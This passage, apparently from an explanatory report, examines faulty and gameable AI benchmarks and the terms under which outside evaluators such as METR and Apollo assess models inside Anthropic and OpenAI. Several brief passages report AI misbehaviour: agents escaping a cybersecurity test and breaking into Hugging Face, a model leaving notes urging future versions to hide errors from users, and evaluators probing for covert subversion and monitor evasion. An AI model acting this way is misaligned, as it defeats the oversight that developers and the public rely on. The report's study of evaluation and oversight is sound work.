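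Fixing a benchmark can also saturate it. After V2's developers removed many faulty tasks, several leading systems scored so close to 100% that the benchmark could hardly rank them. A set of 51 harder tasks separates weaker systems better, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%, but still does not distinguish the top four. Dan and colleagues suggest using the full set to catch regressions, since a product that fails a task every recent system can solve probably has a fault. V2 would then serve as a minimum requirement instead of a way to choose the best model.

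### How common these problems are

Faulty tasks are common in other fields too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor in which one AI agent collects the files for each task and another looks for faults in the instructions, software environment and grading. The auditor flagged major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate was 14.1% for coding, 13.2% for mathematics, 41.5% for medicine and 42.2% for safety. The high safety figure is a concern for gates because developers may use safety benchmarks to help decide whether a model is ready.

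Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, and at least partly with 91%. The true rate could therefore be lower than 25.7%, although the auditor also misses faults. It found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark for command-line agents, had independently fixed. It also flagged both tasks that OpenAI had used as examples in its February post, which the auditor had not seen.

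Average performance on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9% after Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks. Removing tasks that models often fail raises scores whether or not the tasks are faulty, so the increase by itself is weak evidence that they were faulty. Reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 major findings on Verified in a manual check, which is stronger evidence.

Such audits are becoming cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes one that covered 50 complex biology tasks for less than $15. Maintainers could run a similar audit before publishing a benchmark and have people review the results.

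A benchmark with no faulty tasks can still measure the wrong ability. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 articles and found that only 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. SWE-bench is more realistic than most benchmarks, since fewer than 10% of those reviewed used complete real-world tasks. But this realism also contributed to its grading problems, because programmers wrote the original issues and tests to work with each other, often after long discussions, and not to assess someone new to the project.

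Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked AI benchmarks for the two classical kinds of validity, convergent (tests of the same ability should agree) and discriminant (tests of different abilities should differ). They started with 56 benchmarks and 53 models, excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared the rankings on the other 48.

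Capability benchmarks mostly produced similar rankings, but rankings from reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were about as similar across the two categories as within them. Many safety benchmarks with the same stated subject produced different rankings. Some may be poor tests, or words such as "bias" may cover several different things. Desai and colleagues also classified benchmarks by three answer formats and found that sharing a format predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject did.

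BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how this can mislead a developer. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to know. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and its accuracy score is the same either way. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Even so, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models.

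Desai and colleagues excluded multi-turn tasks, so their study did not cover coding agents. They also did not adjust for general ability, which could make a strong model do well on many tests. Even so, a developer that requires models to pass both a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark may be applying much the same gate twice.

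## Chatbot Arena, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3: how a developer can influence its own score

Faults in the tasks and the grading distorted SWE-bench scores, but a developer can also raise its score on a test that works properly and that somebody else runs. On Chatbot Arena, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and could choose which result the public saw. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the answers. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored far higher with software features OpenAI had designed. None of this requires breaking a rule, but it makes a score harder to compare with a rival's.

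### Ranking models by votes

Chatbot Arena started in 2023 as a leaderboard with academic sponsors. It later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The ranking comes entirely from these "battles", with no answer key.

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of scores that best explains who beat whom. On Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

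1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400)).

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their battles, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52%.

The method assumes that a chain of battles connects all the models, and that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. It also assumes that the battles behind each score are a fair sample of the model's performance. A developer that tests several versions and keeps the one with the highest score violates this last assumption.

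### Meta's 27 private variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million battles involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and attributed 27 such variants to Meta, which released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards, and ten to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks, and none from academic laboratories on the main leaderboard. The attribution is an inference, because their data included the models' answers about their own identity. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of their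 other claims but not this count.

Choosing the best of many variants inflates the winner's score because the choice favors variants that scored high by chance. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect but give two different figures for its size: about 100 points for ten variants in their summary of findings, and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. The first figure therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants' scores, and the second about 27.

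LMArena objected that the result depended on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and the two figures support that objection. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high. With only 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 equally good variants would be about 22 points too high.

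Gains of this size can still change a ranking. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer that can hide the lower score can still use that noise to rank higher.

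In a second trial, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. If the published intervals are 95% intervals, the gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, so at least part of it was probably real. LMArena considers it good when testing helps a developer find its best model. But the votes only show which version Arena's visitors prefer, and a rival that enters a single version can't choose the highest scorer from several.

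Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly available version separately. Anyone who had chosen Llama 4 because of the first score would have received a different model from the one tested.

### Access to Arena's data

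Arena's prompts are also useful as training data, and developers receive very different amounts of them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Fully open-source models received another 8.9%. LMArena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8%, and put their share at 40.9%. The researchers' figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement was mostly about which models to call open.

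The imbalance had several causes:

- Private variants collect prompts too. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.
- Arena showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka.
- A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt sent to it. Developers whose models run elsewhere often had to request the data and could get only 20% of it.
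- Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Most of the models it dropped without notice were open ones.

To find out whether the data helped, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts in the style of Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena pointed out that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment did not measure a gain in human votes. Singh and colleagues respond only indirectly, noting that ArenaHard scores correlate 98.6% with Arena's. That correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on such prompts.

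The experiment nevertheless casts doubt on one of LMArena's defences. LMArena says that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so the prompts a model will face are unpredictable, however many variants its developer tests. New prompts prevent a model from memorising answers, but a developer can still learn what Arena's visitors usually ask and which style of answer they like. Training on exam questions in the style of MMLU creates the same problem.

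### How Arena changed its rules

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* did allow anonymous tests of unreleased models. But LMArena also promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear on this point.

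LMArena also said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes after release. The rules that LMArena (2025) published in September were broader, applying a "preliminary" mark to any model tested anonymously before release, but they didn't specify a number of fresh votes, requiring only "enough".

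Collecting new votes is a good way to correct a score that was high by luck. If the old votes stay in the calculation, the lucky excess falls to half once the model has as many new votes as old ones, and to a quarter once it has three times as many. New votes do not correct for gains from training on Arena's prompts or choosing a style that voters like.

By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) had added a rule aimed at cases like Llama 4. A developer that wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two models differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

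Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule. The table compares other parts of the policy with what Singh and colleagues had recommended.

| Issue | Recommendation | Arena's later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of private variants | Publish all of them permanently | Arena sends them privately to the developer |
| Number of private variants | A public limit, such as three at a time | No stated number, subject to capacity |
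| How often models appear | Favour pairs whose results are most uncertain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| Retired models | A public list and equal removal across licence types | A public list |

A developer can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but not a public one, so a reader of the leaderboard can't tell whether a listed model was the only candidate or the best of 30. Pre-release testing is common, as Arena had run more than 300 such tests by May 2025, compared with about 400 public models. Arena also still shares conversation data from these tests to help developers improve their models.

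### Who paid for FrontierMath and who could see it

FrontierMath consists of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems for Epoch AI, which also runs SWE-bench Verified. Many people assumed Epoch AI kept the problems secret from every AI company.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, supplied money and technical expertise, and owns the problems. OpenAI has access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it receives only the problem statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

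Before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, Epoch AI asked OpenAI for permission to name it as a supporter. It received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score of about 25%. Epoch AI then thanked OpenAI for its "support" in an updated paper, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. It explained this only in January 2025, after a complaint titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* appeared on the internet forum LessWrong.

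In a reply there, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that the contract had specifically prevented it from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. He called the lack of openness a mistake. Under the contract, Epoch AI could have told all the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them. The others could not take this into account when they decided whether to contribute.

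Besiroglu also described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Commenters on LessWrong asked for a written agreement and pointed out that a company can leave the problems out of its training data and still use them to decide which experiments to continue. Each such decision is adaptive reuse, which a promise not to train does not rule out.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either. It has denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he personally believed the o3 score was legitimate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which was still unfinished. The affair damaged Epoch AI's claim to independence, but what is known about the score does not justify the word "collapse", which the economist Paul Romer applied to FrontierMath in *A Harsh Lesson About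 the World of Tech*.

A holdout of 50 problems can detect only fairly large distortions. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 25% on both the 250 exposed problems and the holdout. The difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so a gap of up to 13 points could easily be luck. OpenAI also has the holdout's problem statements and could, in principle, have its own experts solve them.

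Epoch AI has the right to publish unfavourable results, which is one part of being independent. But a company whose models it was testing funded FrontierMath, and that company controlled when the public learned about the funding.

### The corrected problems of June 2026

FrontierMath also had many errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected set came out on 12 June, after human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the changes to the main set (Tiers 1–3) and to the hardest problems (Tier 4).

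| Set | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The update therefore affected 147 problems, or 42%. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcement, scores rose while the ranking stayed broadly similar. The ImageNet replication also changed scores much more than rankings. The old set would have worked almost as well for a customer comparing two models, but would have given the wrong number to anyone using a particular score as a threshold.

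A few errors can matter more on a small test, and each FrontierMath Tier 4 problem was worth about two percentage points. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that by January 2026 Epoch AI had found faults in two of the problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the existing answers. The other was in the problem itself, so Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10%.

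The corrections did not change the ownership arrangement. Epoch AI still notes that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of FrontierMath. A developer with that access could check the answer key and report the mistakes that lowered its own models' scores, which its rivals could not do. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of interactive puzzles. A model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules of each puzzle by trying actions. People can solve all the puzzles, but no leading model scored above 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

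To take such a test, a language model needs a harness, a program that shows it the current state of the puzzle, carries out its chosen action and shows it the result. The harness also manages the context, the text the model can consult at that moment. In a long puzzle, the record of earlier moves can become too large to use in full, and the harness then has to shorten or drop parts of it. If it drops the one move that revealed a rule, the model may have to discover the rule again.

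On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which does not depend on the model's provider, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats 62.7% as the comparable figure.

Both scores are for the same model on the same day, so the 37-point difference is not progress over time, but it greatly affects comparisons between models. In July, the foundation had reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra leads it by about 33 points on the comparable score and about 70 on the other, but the larger lead combines a difference between models with a difference between harnesses. Epoch AI's changes to its SWE-bench software in February 2026 raised the same problem for comparisons over time.

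If customers use Astra with OpenAI's context management, the 99.9% score may describe the product better than the 62.7% score does. The higher score is also more cautious for a gate that restricts dangerous abilities, because a company that tested only with a basic harness could underestimate what its system can do. A common harness is fairer for ranking models, but it can still suit one model better than another.

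OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", but this is true only of the second score. Readers could check the claim because the ARC Prize Foundation published both scores and named the harness used for each. On Chatbot Arena, readers usually cannot see the scores that a developer chose not to use.

### Public questions and public procedures

The usual response to gaming is to keep the questions private. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues develop Truong and Koyejo's argument that developers train more broadly for a test they cannot predict. They prove that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome for society if it omits some of the tasks that matter. They also derive an upper limit on how much of a private test's advantage is lost as the developer sees more of it.

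Suppose there are N possible tasks, the evaluator publishes k of them in each round, and the developer starts with a correct view of which tasks matter. After t rounds, the loss to society from the developer's specialisation is at most

4B × kt / (kt + N),

where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any one task. Since the loss can never exceed B anyway, the guarantee becomes empty once the developer has seen a third as many tasks as exist. With 3,000 possible tasks and 100 per round, that takes ten rounds. With 25 per round it takes 40, but the standard error of each score doubles. This is only an upper limit, and a real developer may specialise much less.

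The remedy is again to add kinds of tasks that the test had missed. Chatbot Arena's new prompts may not do this, because they come from much the same visitors as the old ones. A developer that tests 27 variants also learns more about those visitors than a developer that tests one.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university admissions test, follows this approach. Its owner keeps the live questions confidential but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

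An evaluator who tests a commercial model usually sends every question to the developer's servers, where the developer may be able to store it. A private test can therefore leak the first time somebody uses it. A test may also be called private even though some developers have access to it. FrontierMath's problems, for example, were secret from most companies but not from OpenAI.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make a related distinction between publishing questions and publishing procedures. In their model, a benchmark's validity in the next period is

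(1 − rate of decay) × current validity + renewal.

Publishing live questions speeds up a benchmark's decay because developers can train on them, while publishing its procedures helps renewal by making the owner accountable. These procedures cover who governs the benchmark, how the owner chooses question writers and tests for contamination, and when it retires old questions. Esposito and Zhang assumed these opposite effects in their model and did not measure them, but the cases of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 fit the distinction well. If the contract had allowed it, Epoch AI could have disclosed OpenAI's access in November 2024 without revealing any problems.

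They also warn that a company can influence a benchmark without seeing any answers, by steering it towards subjects where its models do well. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this with FrontierMath. A public record of how Epoch AI and OpenAI chose the subjects would make it easier to check whether this happened.

Scoring rules are harder to classify as questions or procedures. Truong and colleagues count them as content and cite economic research in which people spread their effort more widely when they don't know how different measures are weighted. Esposito and Zhang want the methodology to be public. Publishing a gate's scoring rule has a strong advantage, since outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the owner changed it to let a particular model through, but it also shows developers what to optimise.

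Private questions are also harder for outsiders to correct. The review that found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems came about a year and a half after the benchmark's launch, and only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public. Publishing retired questions would let other mathematicians check the answers and estimate how many errors remain in the questions still in use.

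## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI: conditions for independence

Arena and Epoch AI test models from the outside. They see a model's answers, but usually not how its developer trained it or what the developer's own tests found. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies, with access to unreleased models, internal documents and some staff.

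On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do this and give the evaluators "employee-like access". Pressure for such access had grown since July, when a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that work on long tasks by themselves) escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a software company.

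An evaluator working inside a company can examine more. Its independence depends on who chooses and pays it, what it can see, who sets its questions and methods, who can block or edit its findings, whether staff may talk to it freely, and whether it can return to check what has changed.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had brought in six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

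Anthropic has four requirements for those who evaluate its most advanced models, as described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*:

- They need the expertise to analyse what a model can do and to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to share its developer's aims.
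- They must have no stake in Anthropic and must not depend on it financially or operationally.
- Their access must extend beyond the models to how Anthropic trained them and how its safeguards work.
- They must be free to publish what they observe.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and only the upper two come with the freedom to publish.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
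| 1 | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

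### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in a post called "Our first phase of embedded assessments". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the post as offering model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, "based on what each evaluation needs". OpenAI also tied the programme to the White House accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments. Each of the four evaluators has its own subject and terms.

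| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a separate test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI uses in the later stages of training | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
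| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but also publishes findings |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Critics quickly compared the programme with Altman's September promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

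OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The access may be deep, but employees can normally talk to colleagues without having each one approved first. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, pointed out in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

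Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. This conclusion seems right, at least for the first phase.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which doesn't choose its examiners, Anthropic and OpenAI chose all of their outside evaluators.

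A company that selects its evaluators can get milder reports without asking for edits. Some evaluators are stricter than others, so if the company invites back only those whose reports it liked, the remaining evaluators will be more lenient than average, even if all of them are honest. This is the same kind of selection as choosing the best of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena. Evaluators who expect to be selected this way also have a reason to soften their conclusions.

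In many cases OpenAI can also approve or reject individual members of an evaluator's team, according to Mother Jones. Companies have a legitimate reason to vet evaluators, who could take trade secrets to a rival, but the same power would let a company keep out a known critic.

Payment creates a similar pressure. METR avoids the most direct form of it by accepting no payment for its risk assessments, including its report on the Hugging Face incident, according to the *Featured Research* page on its website. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which makes it easier to do without fees. Funders can also have interests, such as shares in an AI company, so a full check of METR's independence would have to cover its funders' interests.

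METR accepts free model access and tokens from AI companies, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company could withdraw these after an unfavourable report. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be operationally independent, but an organisation that studies unreleased models needs the developers' cooperation.

The Hugging Face report led to a dispute about independence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research learned about the incident at OpenAI's offices. A commenter on its LessWrong copy argued that the investigation was not independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could redact the report, refuse future access or stop providing free tokens.

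The commenter's objection goes too far. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Their report also revealed the scale of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A company would be unlikely to want a captive evaluator to disclose that. But the commenter is right that OpenAI had ways to apply pressure, and an evaluator that fears losing access may avoid a sensitive subject before there is anything to redact.

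Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an evaluator to assess a company that might buy it. Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. This work can be valuable, but it is closer to formative evaluation than to an outside check.

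### What the evaluator can see

An evaluator with too little access reviews the company's account of its models instead of the models themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers had much more information than the public, but they had to know what to ask and could not come across a problem that nobody had mentioned to them.

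The six METR employees at Anthropic can now search internal systems themselves, but they still cannot see architecture details, which are trade secrets that can bear directly on safety. A new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, which would make the model harder to monitor. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds these details because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share them, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

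UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access at OpenAI is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information within those limits if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything just because it looks bad.

That promise is hard to enforce. A training record can contain both a trade secret and evidence of a serious fault, and an evaluator that hasn't seen the record can't tell which led OpenAI to withhold it. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports Apollo's argument that a truly independent evaluation requires employee-level access, including to data that a developer might want to hide.

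### Who sets the questions and methods

Even with good access, an evaluator may get a correct answer to the wrong question. In OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company describes its earlier use of independent laboratories as "open-ended testing where outside teams apply their own methods". Apollo's new assessment starts from four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion, meaning secretly working against their developer's intentions.
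2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

These claims are useful because evidence can count against each of them. They also depend on one another. If OpenAI can't detect a model's reasoning about subversion, a lack of recorded attempts is weak evidence that there were none. The claim about training needs checking, since OpenAI has reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving notes for future versions of itself during training, advising them to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

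A fixed list of claims also leaves out some problems. For example, none of the four claims would cover a serious problem that Apollo's team noticed with a model's knowledge of biological weapons. METR has more freedom at OpenAI, because it can choose what to search for and which experiments to run. But its alignment assessment covers only one training run, so it could miss a problem that appeared in another.

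METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Its remit is much wider than Apollo's, but this also means six people have to decide what to leave out.

### Who can block or edit the findings

Evaluators' publication rights have changed within a year. METR wrote the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and the participating companies decided which non-public information could appear in it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a stricter arrangement from July and August. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring system but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own.

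Readers of a redacted summary can't tell a minor omission from a major one. Suppose evaluators find that a monitoring system misses 30% of serious incidents, and the company removes the figure as confidential. Readers might then learn only that the system "has gaps", which would also be true if it missed 1%.

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow more openness in their newer arrangements. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. It can't restore the passage, but a public complaint would embarrass Anthropic, which gives the company a reason to limit redactions.

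Apollo has a similar right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can check them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo could therefore publish a damaging conclusion that readers have to take largely on trust, though this is still much better than giving OpenAI a veto.

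Neither company offered these terms at first. Reuters reported no more than three days before Anthropic's announcement that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to CNA, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

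A company can act on its own assessment before an outside review appears, and the review can't influence a decision already made, even if nothing in it is redacted. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

### Whether staff may speak freely

Employees often know things that a company left out of its documents, such as which test was rushed or which warning a manager ignored. Von Arx says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If employees need permission to talk, the evaluator hears mainly from people the company trusts to represent it well.

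Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for the excluded categories. At OpenAI, Apollo may speak only to employees the company has selected, although it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee can't raise a concern in confidence.

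Apollo can publish something it learned in a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours, but it is a problem when an employee's memory is the only evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Contact with evaluators was already a sensitive subject at OpenAI because of a dispute over three dismissals. On 8 October, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang published a letter about their dismissals, which had taken place the week before. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

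All three dispute OpenAI's reasons. Korbak said the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had previously needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

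OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not explain it. The company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

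The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have reasons it can't disclose, and the researchers can't easily rebut accusations that nobody has spelled out. Either way, an employee who knows only that colleagues lost their jobs after working with METR may decide to say less to the next evaluator.

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models and support open discussion with outside researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Apollo's terms, announced in November, provide a clear rule in the form of a list of approved employees, but this is probably not the kind of rule the three researchers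 wanted.

### Time, people and the chance to follow up

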